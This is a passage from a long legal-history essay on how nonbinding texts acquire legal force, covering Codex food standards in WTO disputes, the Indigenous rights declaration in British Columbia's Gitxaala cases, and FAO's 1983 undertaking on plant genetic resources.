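The convention seems to have inherited one weakness from the guidelines, the undefined word "significance." But the negotiators did change other parts of the older text, widening the lists of facilities covered and countries to notify and reversing the rule on confidentiality. They could also have set a numerical threshold or let the IAEA decide what counted as significant. Five months was probably too short to agree on either, and the experts of 1984 had not proposed a number even without that time pressure. Without the guidelines, the convention would probably have been just as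 vague about significance and less precise about the contents of a report.

The drafters of the Rotterdam Convention had much more experience to draw on. Since 1989, UNEP and FAO had learned from the voluntary procedure which governments replied, how long they took and which products caused trouble. The drafters could not learn from this how the convention's consensus rule would work, because the voluntary procedure had no such rule.

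## Voluntary food standards in world trade law

In the Rotterdam Convention, governments rewrote a voluntary procedure as treaty articles. For food safety, they instead wrote a trade treaty that refers to a large body of existing voluntary standards, which gave the standards legal weight without changing their wording.

The standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies, FAO and the World Health Organization (WHO), have run since 1963. Its members are governments, and it aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. The collection of standards, called the *Codex Alimentarius* (Latin for "food code"), covers pesticide and veterinary drug residues, additives, hygiene, labelling and the composition of foods. All of it is advisory under Codex's own general principles.

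A typical standard limits how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. A committee of independent scientists estimates how much of the drug a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk, usually by dividing the highest dose that had no effect in animals by 100. It then recommends a limit for each kind of meat that keeps consumers below that amount. Governments comment on the draft twice, and Codex adopts it at the last of eight steps, normally by consensus. If any member asks for a vote, a simple majority decides.

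### The three options in Article 3

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* took effect on 1 January 1995 as part of the package of treaties that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It covers national rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, diseases and pests, and is meant to stop governments from using such rules as disguised trade barriers. The agreement refers throughout to "international standards, guidelines or recommendations", which an annex defines, for food safety, as those Codex has established.

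This is incorporation by reference, but the reference is to an organisation's standards rather than to one fixed document. A standard that Codex adopts next year will also count, without any further decision by the WTO's members.

Article 3 gives a government three options where a Codex standard exists. The table describes them as the WTO's appeals judges interpreted them in 1998.

| Article | What the government's rule does | Legal position |
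|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Conforms to the standard | The treaty presumes that the rule is lawful, though a challenger may try to prove otherwise |
| 3.1 | Is based on the standard, perhaps using only some of its elements | No presumption either way, and a challenger must make the initial case |
| 3.3 | Protects health more strictly than the standard | Lawful if the government has a scientific justification, including an assessment of the risk |

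Article 5.7 allows a government that lacks enough evidence for a risk assessment to adopt provisional measures. The government must then look for the missing information and review the measures within a reasonable time.

### Hormones in beef

Farmers in the United States and Canada give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The EU restricted the practice in 1981 and banned it in 1988, for imported meat as well as its own. The dispute concerned six hormones, three that occur naturally in humans and cattle and three synthetic ones.

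In July 1995 Codex adopted standards for five of the six hormones. It considered limits on the natural hormones "unnecessary", because the residues in treated meat were tiny compared with what the human body makes. For two synthetic hormones, zeranol and trenbolone, it allowed 2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and 10 in liver. The EU allowed no residues from growth promotion. The United States and Canada brought complaints against it at the WTO, in the case known as *EC–Hormones* (the EU's official name at the WTO was then the European Communities).

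The EU argued that the WTO panel should disregard the Codex standards because Codex had adopted them by only 33 votes to 29. It also said that work on them had begun long before the trade agreement existed, when governments could not have known that advisory standards would become "binding". The panel replied that under the agreement only the existence of a standard mattered, not the size of the majority or the date when discussions began. The claim that governments could not have known was in any case weak for the final vote, which took place six months after the agreement came into force.

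The panel then decided that a rule is "based on" a standard only if it provides the same level of protection. Codex allowed some residues and the EU allowed none, so the EU had broken Article 3.1 unless it could justify its stricter rule under Article 3.3, which the panel treated as an exception.

The EU appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal. In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the judges rejected the view that "based on" a standard means the same as "conforming to" it. A rule that conforms to a standard must comply with it, whereas a rule based on a standard may adopt only some of its elements. The agreement uses both phrases, sometimes in neighbouring paragraphs, and the judges inferred that the negotiators chose each deliberately. Canada suggested that the difference was accidental but could not support this.

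The judges also found that the panel's reading, which required governments to match Codex standards at once, would turn recommendations into "binding norms". They took Article 3's aim of harmonising national rules "on as wide a basis as possible" to be a goal for the future. They would not lightly assume that states had accepted the heavier of two possible obligations, and said this would require "treaty language far more specific and compelling". They added that governments have an "autonomous right" to choose stricter protection, so a country that challenges a stricter rule must make the initial case against it.

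The EU lost the case anyway. The judges held that a government using Article 3.3 must still base its rule on a risk assessment under Article 5.1, and the EU had none that reasonably supported the ban. The studies it cited on residues of these hormones in meat had found the meat safe if farmers followed good practice. The studies that pointed to a cancer risk, including a 1987 review by WHO's cancer research agency, dealt with hormones in general, not the small amounts left in treated beef. The judges did clear the EU of disguised protectionism, noting that Europeans were genuinely anxious about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs.

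So a government that copies a Codex standard is presumed to be acting lawfully, but it may set stricter rules if it produces scientific evidence for them. The reports of Codex's expert committee also affected the outcome, since they were among the strongest evidence against the EU.

### Leaving precaution undecided

The EU also defended its ban with the precautionary principle, which it called a general rule of customary international law. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a "principle", and "approach" was the word governments had used in Rio Principle 15. Canada described it as an emerging principle that might become law.

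The Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide between them. It observed that the International Court of Justice, in a judgment on a Danube dam project four months earlier, had not identified precaution as a new norm of environmental law.

It then explained that the food agreement reflects precaution, though not as a separate rule, in Article 5.7 and in the right to choose stricter protection than Codex recommends. A panel judging whether a government has enough evidence should remember that responsible governments commonly act with "prudence and precaution" where the harm to health may be irreversible. But the principle could not override the duty to assess risks, because the negotiators had not written it into the agreement as an excuse for breaking other provisions. The EU had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, the one provision that allows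 a government to act before the evidence is complete.

### Who may sell sardines

A second WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers mandatory product rules such as labelling requirements. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" these rules unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. The agreement does not name Codex, but the EU accepted that Codex is a recognised standards body.

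An EU regulation of 1989 reserved the name "sardines" for preserved fish of one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European waters. Peru, which exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*, complained about the regulation in March 2001, according to the US Trade Representative's *Trade Description of Sardines*. Peru relied on a standard that the Codex Alimentarius Commission had first adopted in 1978. The current text, *Codex Standard for Canned Sardines and Sardine-Type Products* (1981), covers 21 species, including Peru's. It allows only *Sardina pilchardus* to be sold simply as "sardines". Companies may sell the others as "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name.

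The EU argued that the last item stood alone, so each country could choose between "X sardines" and the fish's common name. The commas in the English sentence left some room for this reading. The French text has no comma before the last item and introduces all four items as meanings of "X". The WTO Appellate Body used the French text to support Peru's reading.

The EU also argued that a standard counts only if the organisation adopted it by consensus. The agreement took most of its definition of a "standard" from a nonbinding guide by two private standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The guide describes a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The agreement kept the requirement for a recognised body but left out consensus. The judges concluded that the omission was deliberate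 and rejected the EU's argument.

The remaining question was whether the EU had used the Codex standard "as a basis for" its regulation. The EU argued that a "rational relationship" between the two was enough, and pointed out that its regulation followed the part of the standard on *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges required a "very strong and very close relationship" and held that, at a minimum, a rule cannot be based on a standard that it contradicts. A government also could not pick only the parts it liked, since the treaty refers to all the relevant ones. The EU insisted that its regulation did not concern other species, and the judges compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern anyone under 16.

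Finally, the EU argued that European shoppers understand "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The panel found this unproven for most member states, and thought a label such as "Peruvian sardines" would tell shoppers what they were buying. The Appellate Body put the burden of proof on Peru but agreed that Peru had met it. The EU lost, and in 2003 it amended the regulation to let exporters of the Pacific fish use the word "sardines" together with the scientific name.

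The outcome differs from *EC–Hormones* partly because that case concerned health. Governments have an express right to protect health more strictly than Codex recommends, and the judges were reluctant to weaken it. Governments have no comparable right when it comes to naming fish.

### Close votes at Codex

Governments were already arguing at Codex over growth hormones before the WTO existed. In 1991 members voted on standards for four hormones and adopted none. The close votes that followed therefore do not prove that the trade agreements caused the conflict, but the records of those meetings contain better evidence that the agreements made the outcomes matter more to governments.

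The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report on its July 1995 session notes the "new role" that the WTO agreements gave its standards. France reserved its position on some cereal standards because their optional provisions might serve as a reference at the WTO. Members also complained that the session had been too short for proper debate "in light of the new relevance of Codex standards".

At that session the EU's members wanted to postpone the hormone standards until after a scientific conference later in the year. Their motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and Codex adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. An observer from the European Commission protested that the secrecy contradicted Codex's commitment to transparency, and warned that the Commission might rethink its participation. The Netherlands,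 Sweden and Finland dissociated themselves from the warning, and the United Kingdom dissociated itself from the whole statement.

Members next considered limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, and this time the motion to postpone passed by 33 votes to 31. Codex had still not adopted the limits twenty years later, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). As a result, exporters of beef from cattle treated with the growth hormones have a Codex standard to cite, but exporters of milk from cows treated with somatotropin do not.

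Governments could still truthfully describe the standards as voluntary. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the hormone limits were "not binding on codex member countries", according to Hansard (1995). That was correct about Codex, but it left out the trade agreement.

The narrowest vote concerned ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean. After Codex failed to adopt limits in 2011, American trade and agriculture officials issued a joint statement about the decision (USTR, 2011). A year later members approved limits for pigs and cattle by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 2012). The opponents included the EU, China, India and Russia (Council of the European Union, *Ractopamine*, 2012).

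The American delegation counted the result among decisions that "affirmed the importance of science" (USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012)). European officials saw it as a threat to Codex's credibility. A draft statement for EU ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), attributes the "increased legal relevance" of Codex standards to the WTO agreements. Its proposals include letting Codex suspend work on a standard until members agree, and some delegations wanted to require a large majority for any vote. The draft also urges the EU to lobby other governments well before controversial decisions and supports keeping the EU's ban on ractopamine.

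The negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention had dealt with a similar difficulty by requiring consensus to list a chemical, and a few countries have blocked listings ever since. Codex kept the option of a majority vote, so it can still adopt standards, but a large minority of governments reject some of them. In 2023 it adopted limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter, by 88 votes to 49 with 11 abstentions (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

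American law now also provides for public notice of Codex's work. The U.S. Codex Office issued one such notice, *International Standard-Setting Activities* (2023), under the statutes that carry out the trade agreements.

### Deciding what counts as international

If a standard can decide a trade dispute, governments need to know which organisations can set one. The WTO Appellate Body considered this question in 2012 in *US–Tuna II*, a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna.

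American law denied the "dolphin-safe" label to tuna from boats that chase and encircle dolphins to catch the fish swimming beneath them. Much of Mexico's fleet used this method, supervised by a regional treaty organisation. The organisation had its own label for catches in which no dolphin died or suffered serious injury. Mexico argued that this label was an international standard and that the United States should have based its rules on it. The panel agreed that the label was an international standard, and the United States appealed.

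The agreement on technical barriers does not define "international standard". In 2000, the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, in which every member has a seat, adopted a decision on how organisations should develop such standards. Its principles include transparency, consensus and openness to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. Although the committee cannot amend the agreement, the Appellate Body treated the decision as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties about what their treaty means. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires judges to take such agreements into account.

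Countries could join the dolphin organisation only by invitation, which required the agreement of the existing parties. The judges concluded that it was not open to all WTO members, so its label was not an international standard. Mexico lost this part of its case because the judges used a text to interpret the law that governments had written twelve years earlier as guidance for standards bodies.

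The committee's principle of consensus is in tension with *EC–Sardines*, in which the judges ruled that a standard needs no consensus under the agreement. They stressed that they were not telling standards bodies how to adopt their own texts. An outvoted government could now try to use the 2000 decision against a standard that Codex passed by two votes. This argument would have a better chance in a labelling case than under the food safety agreement, which names Codex directly.

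### Enforcement without an Appellate Body

Even at its strongest, the WTO could not force a government to change its law. A country that won a case could ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. The United States and Canada did this in 1999 over the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and the EU kept the ban despite the tariffs.

The system is now weaker because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when the United States' block on new appointments left it with fewer than the three judges it needs for a case. Panels still issue reports, which the WTO's members adopt almost automatically, making them binding on the parties. But members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which now has no judges. Some members, including the EU,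 China and Canada, have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. If *EC–Hormones* arose today, the EU could block the panel's report in the American case and avoid authorised retaliation by the United States, but its appeal against Canada would go to arbitration.

The duties in the agreements remain in force, and some of them work without judges. Under Article 5.8 of the food safety agreement, an exporting country can demand an explanation for a rule that is not based on the relevant standard, and the importing country must give one. A government that adopts the Codex limit can easily answer such a request, which is a reason to adopt it even if no panel ever hears the case.

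### What authors of voluntary standards should expect

The experts who wrote the sardine standard in the 1970s were trying to decide what companies should print on a tin. They could not have foreseen that judges would compare the commas in two language versions of it to decide whether the EU had broken a treaty. A later treaty or statute could also change the legal effect of other voluntary technical standards, including those now being developed for evaluating AI models.

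Calling a standard voluntary does not prevent its use against a government. The agreement on technical barriers defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory", so making a text optional meets one of the conditions for that use. Drafters have more control over the content. They can separate minimum requirements from advice, check that translations match, and record why they chose a number or an exception, in case someone later has to interpret it.

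In 1995, Codex decided to put a notice above the advisory quality provisions it had moved into appendices to several standards, explaining that the usual procedure for accepting standards did not apply to them. At the same session, members noted that, even with the notice, the provisions were still a "standard" under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, and referred the problem to a committee.

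## Indigenous peoples and "free, prior and informed consent"

Codex standards gained legal weight because governments referred to them in a trade treaty. Canadian legislators have done something similar with a whole human rights text, the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it is nonbinding. Its most disputed phrase is "free, prior and informed consent", which means that a people agrees without pressure, before the government decides, and with knowledge of what the decision involves.

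### Does consent mean a veto?

Under Article 32(2) of the Declaration, states "shall consult and cooperate in good faith" with the Indigenous peoples concerned "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving mines, dams or similar projects that affect their lands. Article 19 uses almost the same wording for new laws and administrative measures.

Part of the phrase was already in binding law. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on Indigenous and tribal peoples in 1989, and about two dozen states have ratified it. The convention requires governments to consult "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". For relocation it requires "free and informed consent", but a government that cannot get consent may still move people after a legal procedure such as a public inquiry. Article 10 of the nonbinding Declaration took up this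 treaty language and made it stricter by leaving out the exception.

Governments that fear a veto point out that "in order to obtain" states the purpose of consulting, much as "with the objective of" does in the labour convention. They can also contrast this wording with Article 10, under which no relocation shall take place "without" consent. The drafting history also supports their reading. A 1994 draft by UN experts would have let Indigenous peoples "require that States obtain" their consent before approving a project, but negotiators later replaced this with a duty to consult.

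The opposing argument is that a government is not consulting in good faith to obtain consent if it will approve the mine regardless of the answer, and that consent means little if refusing it changes nothing. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position. He thought the Declaration gave no general veto, but that a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory creates a strong presumption against going ahead without that people's consent. This seems the best reading of the text as a whole, though the threshold of "significant" impact comes from Anaya, not Article 32.

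### Four votes against

The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against. All four have large Indigenous land claims within their borders and objected to the articles on land. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected to consent as a possible veto. New Zealand said that its entire territory might fall under the article on traditional lands, and that a veto for some citizens implied different classes of citizenship. The United States complained mainly that the text was unclear, especially on self-determination.

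African governments had delayed the vote for almost a year, largely because they feared that self-determination would encourage secession. To win their support, the sponsors amended Article 46 so that the Declaration may not be read as "authorizing or encouraging any action which would dismember or impair" the territorial integrity or political unity of states. The wording comes from another nonbinding text, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. The 1970 text protected only states whose governments represent the whole people without distinction, a condition that the 2007 Declaration omits.

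The four opponents all changed their positions within about three years, but each added qualifications.

- Australia endorsed the Declaration in April 2009 and said that its land rights laws would not change.
- New Zealand followed in April 2010, subject to its existing legal and constitutional arrangements.
- Canada called the text "aspirational" in November 2010 and denied that it reflected customary international law.
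- The United States announced its support in December 2010. It understood the consent provisions to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders".

Canada endorsed the Declaration again in May 2016, this time without the qualifications.

### A judgment and a treaty

The first important use of the phrase in binding law came eleven weeks after the vote. The Saramaka, a people in Suriname descended from Africans who escaped slavery, took their government to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for granting logging and mining concessions on their territory. Suriname had not ratified the labour convention, so the Court relied on the right to property in the American human rights treaty of 1969, a right that the worldwide Covenants left out. The Court interpreted that right in light of other texts, including Article 32 of the new Declaration,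 and noted that Suriname had voted for the Declaration.

In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (November 2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consultation, a share of the benefits, and an independent study of environmental and social effects before any concession. For large-scale projects with a major impact, it also required free, prior and informed consent, which goes further than Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The Court used the nonbinding declaration to interpret a binding treaty, and Suriname's vote for the declaration strengthened the case against it.

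Governments were more cautious when they wrote a treaty themselves. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 supplements the biodiversity convention and regulates access to genetic resources, such as plants that a drug company wants to study. Its preamble notes the Declaration, but its consent clauses omit the word "free" and qualify the remaining requirement for consent.

| Text | What the state must do about consent |
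|---|---|
| Labour convention, Article 6, 1989 (treaty) | Consult "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent" |
| UN experts' draft, 1994 (nonbinding) | "obtain" consent before approving a project |
| Declaration, Article 32(2), 2007 (nonbinding) | Consult and cooperate "in order to obtain" consent |
| *Saramaka*, 2007 (judgment) | Consult, and for large projects with a major impact also obtain consent |
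| Nagoya Protocol, Article 6, 2010 (treaty) | Take measures, "as appropriate" and under domestic law, so that users obtain "prior informed consent or approval and involvement" |

The Protocol's duty also applies only where a community has an "established right" to grant access to the resource. A state whose law recognises no such right can therefore argue that it owes the community nothing under this clause.

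### How Canada enacted the Declaration

British Columbia's legislature passed the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act in November 2019, with no votes against. Canada's Parliament passed a similar statute for federal law in 2021. Section 3 of the provincial Act requires the government, "in consultation and cooperation with" Indigenous peoples, to "take all measures necessary" to make the province's laws consistent with the Declaration. Other sections require an action plan and annual reports. Neither statute rewrites the Declaration's articles as statutory duties. In 2021 the province also amended its Interpretation Act to require courts to read every provincial law "as being consistent with the Declaration".

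This is incorporation by reference, but the incorporated text is very different from a Codex limit on drug residues, which a judge can compare with the amount of a drug in meat. The Declaration's 46 articles range from prohibitions to broad goals.

In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada remarked that the federal statute had "incorporated" the Declaration into "the country's domestic positive law", though the case did not depend on this point. In *Gitxaala and the Conundrum of UNDRIP Implementing Legislation*, a commentary on the University of Calgary's law blog, Bankes (2025) recalls complaining at the time that the Court had not compared the Act's wording with that of statutes that implement treaties.

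### The Gitxaała case at trial

Under British Columbia's mining law, which dates back to 1859, "free miners" can register claims to unclaimed public land online and then explore and dig there for minerals. They need further permits to mine commercially, and the province consulted First Nations only at that later stage. The Gitxaała Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation, whose land claims are still unsettled, argued in court that the system violated both the constitution and the Declaration.

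*Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner)* (2023) was decided by Justice Ross of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, which is a trial court despite its name. The First Nations won on their constitutional argument. A Canadian government must consult when it knows of an Indigenous claim to land and plans something that might harm that claim. Ross found that mineral claims harmed places of cultural and spiritual importance and the First Nations' asserted right to own the minerals and profit from them. The judge gave the province 18 months to design a system of consultation.

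The First Nations lost the part of their case that relied on the Declaration. The province's human rights commissioner, who had joined the case, argued that the Act had made the entire Declaration law, because one of its stated purposes is "to affirm the application of the Declaration to the laws of British Columbia". The First Nations did not go that far. Ross rejected the argument partly by comparing the Act with a provincial statute on foreign arbitration, which simply states that a UN convention "applies in British Columbia", and reasoned that a legislature that wanted so large a change would have used equally plain words. Another of the Act's purposes is "to contribute to the implementation" of the Declaration, which suggests that the work is unfinished. The minister who introduced the bill had also told legislators that it would not "in and of itself" give the Declaration legal force.

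On section 3, the remaining issue, Ross accepted that judges can compare a law with the Declaration but held that the section does not give them that task. In Ross's view, "must" applies to taking measures, not to consistency, and the opening words about consultation leave the government and Indigenous peoples to decide which laws are inconsistent. Ross did use the Act to help interpret the mining statute.

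### The appeal

The province did not appeal the ruling on consultation, and in March 2025 it introduced a consultation step for new claims. The First Nations appealed the ruling on the Declaration, and on 5 December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled in their favour, two to one.

Justice Dickson, for the majority, agreed with Ross that the Act does not turn the Declaration's articles into new rights that people can sue to enforce. But the majority held that the Act brings the whole Declaration into provincial law with immediate effect as a guide to interpretation. Courts should presume that provincial laws are consistent with the Declaration unless the legislature has clearly provided otherwise.

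How closely a law must match the Declaration depends on the article. Dickson wrote that the Declaration mixes binding international rights and general principles with minimum standards and aspirations. A law should "clearly conform" to a binding right or principle, but "general harmony" is enough for a standard or aspiration. Courts may therefore have to investigate an article's international status before applying it.

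The majority also held that courts can decide whether a law is inconsistent with the Declaration. Otherwise, a government could deny every inconsistency and never have to consult about fixing any. Justice Riley, dissenting, agreed that the Declaration was part of provincial law but thought the Act left disputes over consistency outside the courts.

The mining system fell short of Article 32(2), which requires at least consultation, because the trial court had already found that the province did not consult before granting claims. The majority therefore did not have to decide what "consent" adds. OKT (2025), a law firm that represented a company supporting the First Nations, notes that the judges expressly left open whether free, prior and informed consent is a binding international right. They also did not rule on a veto, the feature of Article 32 that Canada had opposed in 2007.

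The remedy was also limited. The majority declared the system inconsistent with the Declaration but did not strike it down. Existing mineral claims did not lapse, and the government remained responsible for working out a solution with Indigenous peoples.

### Should legislators enact a declaration?

Critics argue that the legislature gave legal effect to a text that nobody drafted as a statute. Negotiators had accepted broad phrases in 2007 partly because the result would be nonbinding. In 2014, before the Act existed, a British Columbia judge declined to rely on the Declaration, partly because it was "too general in nature to provide real guidance to courts". The business law firm McCarthy Tétrault warns in *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP* that the 2025 ruling creates uncertainty and a new basis for challenging project approvals.

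The majority's method gives the critics some support. Dickson had to sort the articles into rights, standards and aspirations because the legislature had not. Bankes, who otherwise defends the judgment, thinks the sorting is unnecessary. The Interpretation Act requires courts to read laws consistently with the Declaration and does not distinguish between articles, so Bankes thinks courts should give weight to all of them.

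Supporters answer that governments should mean what they endorse. According to OKT, the majority described the Act as containing a "binding Crown promise" (in Canada, "the Crown" means the state). Officials must act as though the rights in the Declaration apply, even when nobody has sued. Bankes argues that the ruling falls far short of enacting the Declaration as a statute, and that a declaration of inconsistency is needed to prompt good-faith consultation.

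An older provincial case bears on both arguments. A local government statute included the principle that "notice and consultation is needed" before the province takes actions that directly affect regional districts. In 2011 the Court of Appeal held that this created no enforceable duty. Justice Newbury nevertheless thought it regrettable that the province had enacted principles it did not intend to have legal effect, since districts might have relied on them. She suggested moving such statements back to preambles. That advice fits the Declaration Act's purposes section better than section 3, where "must take all measures necessary" is hard to read as an aspiration. The legislature could have named the articles it was ready to apply at once and set a timetable for the others. It left that choice to later consultation, and the courts had to deal with the Act before the consultation was complete.

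### The plan to repeal the Act

After the ruling, Premier David Eby promised to amend the Act by the summer of 2026. Waters (2026) reports in *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained* that Eby proposed suspending it after First Nations leaders called the approach "totally unacceptable", and then put off any change until at least October. In May the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the province's appeal. It later allowed several other provinces, many First Nations, rights groups and mining companies to take part, according to MiningWatch Canada's *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026).

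The Conservatives won the provincial election that autumn after campaigning to repeal the Act. On 2 December 2026 the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, announced that the province had asked the Supreme Court to postpone the hearing until after the legislature's spring 2027 session. She said that repeal would make "all or virtually all aspects of the appeal moot", quoted in The Canadian Press' *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026). She blamed the Act for "significant economic uncertainty" and also said that repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations.

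In the commentary *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC*, Brown (2026), a member of the Gitxaała Nation, disputes the economic argument for repeal. Brown argues that Indigenous land title existed before the Act and would outlast it, so repeal would remove a framework for settling disputes without resolving them.

Repeal would also leave some of the Declaration's legal influence intact. The instruction to read provincial laws consistently with it is in the Interpretation Act, which the legislature would have to amend separately. The 2021 statute would still apply to federal law. The majority also treated some of the Declaration's rights, including self-determination, as already part of customary international law or binding treaties, and Canadian courts presume that statutes respect those rights even in provinces with no such Act. Consent is the least certain part.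 If the Supreme Court never hears the appeal, it would need another case to decide whether "in order to obtain" requires more than consultation.

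## Declarations whose wording was reversed or never became law

British Columbia's legislature gave a declaration legal force, but the province's politicians later turned against it. The wording of other nonbinding texts never became law. In 1983 the members of FAO, the UN's food agency, agreed that the world's seeds should be available to everyone without restriction. A 1992 treaty instead gave each government control over access to seeds in its own territory. Governments also agreed on principles for managing forests in 1992, but they have never turned these into a global treaty.

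### Seeds as a heritage of mankind

Plant breeders make new crop varieties by crossing existing plants, including the wild relatives of crops and landraces, which are old varieties that farmers have selected over generations. In the resolution reproduced in FAO's *Plant genetic resources*, member states recognised that developing countries had most of this material but often lacked the facilities to breed from it.

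The resolution of 23 November 1983 adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources. Article 1 calls it a "universally accepted principle" that plant genetic resources are a heritage of mankind and should therefore be available "without restriction". The definition covers landraces, wild plants, commercial varieties and lines that breeders are still developing, so a seed company's experimental wheat had the same status as a farmer's traditional maize.

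Some delegates noticed at once that the text was inconsistent. Under Article 5, governments would supply samples free of charge, in exchange for other samples, or "on mutually agreed terms". According to FAO's *Plant Genetic Resources*, a verbatim record of the debate, Belgium's delegate objected that such terms were themselves a restriction. Mexico's delegate answered that each state would declare its own limits when it joined, as Article 11 allowed. The drafters could state an absolute principle because any government could opt out of part of it.

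Mexico and other developing countries had wanted a binding convention but accepted a voluntary text, the Undertaking, on the assumption that those who joined would act in good faith. FAO's legal counsel told delegates that a government joining it would be making a declaration that was "strongly morally binding" but created no legal obligation to other governments.

### Objections from two sides

Eight industrial countries, including the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom, entered reservations when FAO adopted the Undertaking, according to FAO's *Revision of the International Undertaking* (1994). Their main concern was plant breeders' rights, a form of intellectual property that lets the breeder of a new variety control its sale for a fixed period. The observer from UPOV, the international union of states that sets the rules for these rights, said in the 1983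 debate that forcing breeders to hand over material they were still using would be illegal, and in some countries unconstitutional.

Governments later explained their objections in letters, which FAO's *Country and International Institutions' Response to Resolution 8/83* (1985) reproduces in part. Denmark supported free availability for research and breeding, but pointed out that the government had no right to give away private breeders' lines. France regretted that the Undertaking did not mention the convention on breeders' rights, and said it would keep applying that convention strictly.

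FAO's *Progress Report on the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources* (1986) counted 81 adherents, 25 of which had stated reservations. Nineteen countries had objected because of breeders' rights, and three of these, Australia, Canada and the United States, cited those rights as an obstacle to joining.

A smaller group objected to free exchange itself. Argentina, Colombia, Cuba, Jamaica, Mexico and Turkey, together with West Germany, said their own laws would limit what they could supply. Several of these countries are rich in the plants that breeders want. Mexico had argued for a binding convention three years earlier.

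In 1983 the observer for an international consumers' organisation had explained why free exchange might look like a bad deal to such countries. Sudan had given away a traditional sorghum called zera-zera, which became the basis of hybrid grain sorghums, and a company then tried to sell Sudan a hybrid bred from it. The observer predicted that only industrial countries would benefit from the exceptions, because poor countries would go on supplying landraces for free while the improved seed remained private property.

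### The interpretations of 1989 and 1991

FAO's staff suggested three ways to deal with the reservations: leave them alone, agree on an interpretation, or amend the text. An amendment that some states rejected would have left two versions of the Undertaking in use. Members chose interpretation. At FAO's request, UPOV, the organisation that defended breeders' rights, helped draft the text reconciling those rights with the Undertaking.

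Developing countries wanted something in return for recognizing breeders' rights. In 1986 a working group proposed that any such recognition should go together with rights for farmers in the countries where the breeders' material originated, as Farmers' Rights' *First Meetings of the Working Group* recounts. The group reasoned that these plants were the work of many generations.

Members adopted both ideas in November 1989. The texts are in FAO's *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*. Under the first resolution, breeders' rights were "not incompatible" with the Undertaking, and states could impose the "minimum restrictions" on exchange that their legal obligations required. "Free access" also did not mean free of charge, and only countries that had joined the Undertaking could receive its benefits.

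The second resolution endorsed farmers' rights, which it based on farmers' past, present and future work in conserving and improving plants. It placed these rights with "the International Community, as trustee", so no farmer or village could exercise them. An international fund was supposed to pay for conservation and breeding programmes, mainly in developing countries.

A third resolution, in November 1991, made the heritage of mankind "subject to" the sovereignty of states over their plant genetic resources. It also let breeders and farmers decide whether to share material they were still developing.

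The three resolutions left the wording of Article 1 unchanged, but together they excluded breeders' unfinished lines, protected the owners of commercial varieties, and gave governments the final say over everything else. Breeders gained more than farmers because breeders' rights were already enforceable in many industrial countries and were getting stronger, whereas the fund for farmers' rights still did not exist in 1994.

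### What the treaties made binding

Negotiators agreed on the text of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Nairobi in May 1992, six months after the third resolution. Under Article 15, states have "sovereign rights" over their natural resources, and national governments have authority over access to genetic resources. The convention's preamble calls the conservation of biological diversity a "common concern of humankind", which does not give anyone a claim to another country's plants.

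The Undertaking alone does not explain this reversal. Sovereignty over natural resources had appeared in UN resolutions for decades, and governments were negotiating the convention while FAO was preparing its 1991 resolution, so either text could have influenced the other. Developing countries would probably have insisted on sovereignty even without the Undertaking. But it had applied open access to seeds in the broadest terms, and the exemptions for breeders showed the countries that supplied landraces how one-sided open access could become.

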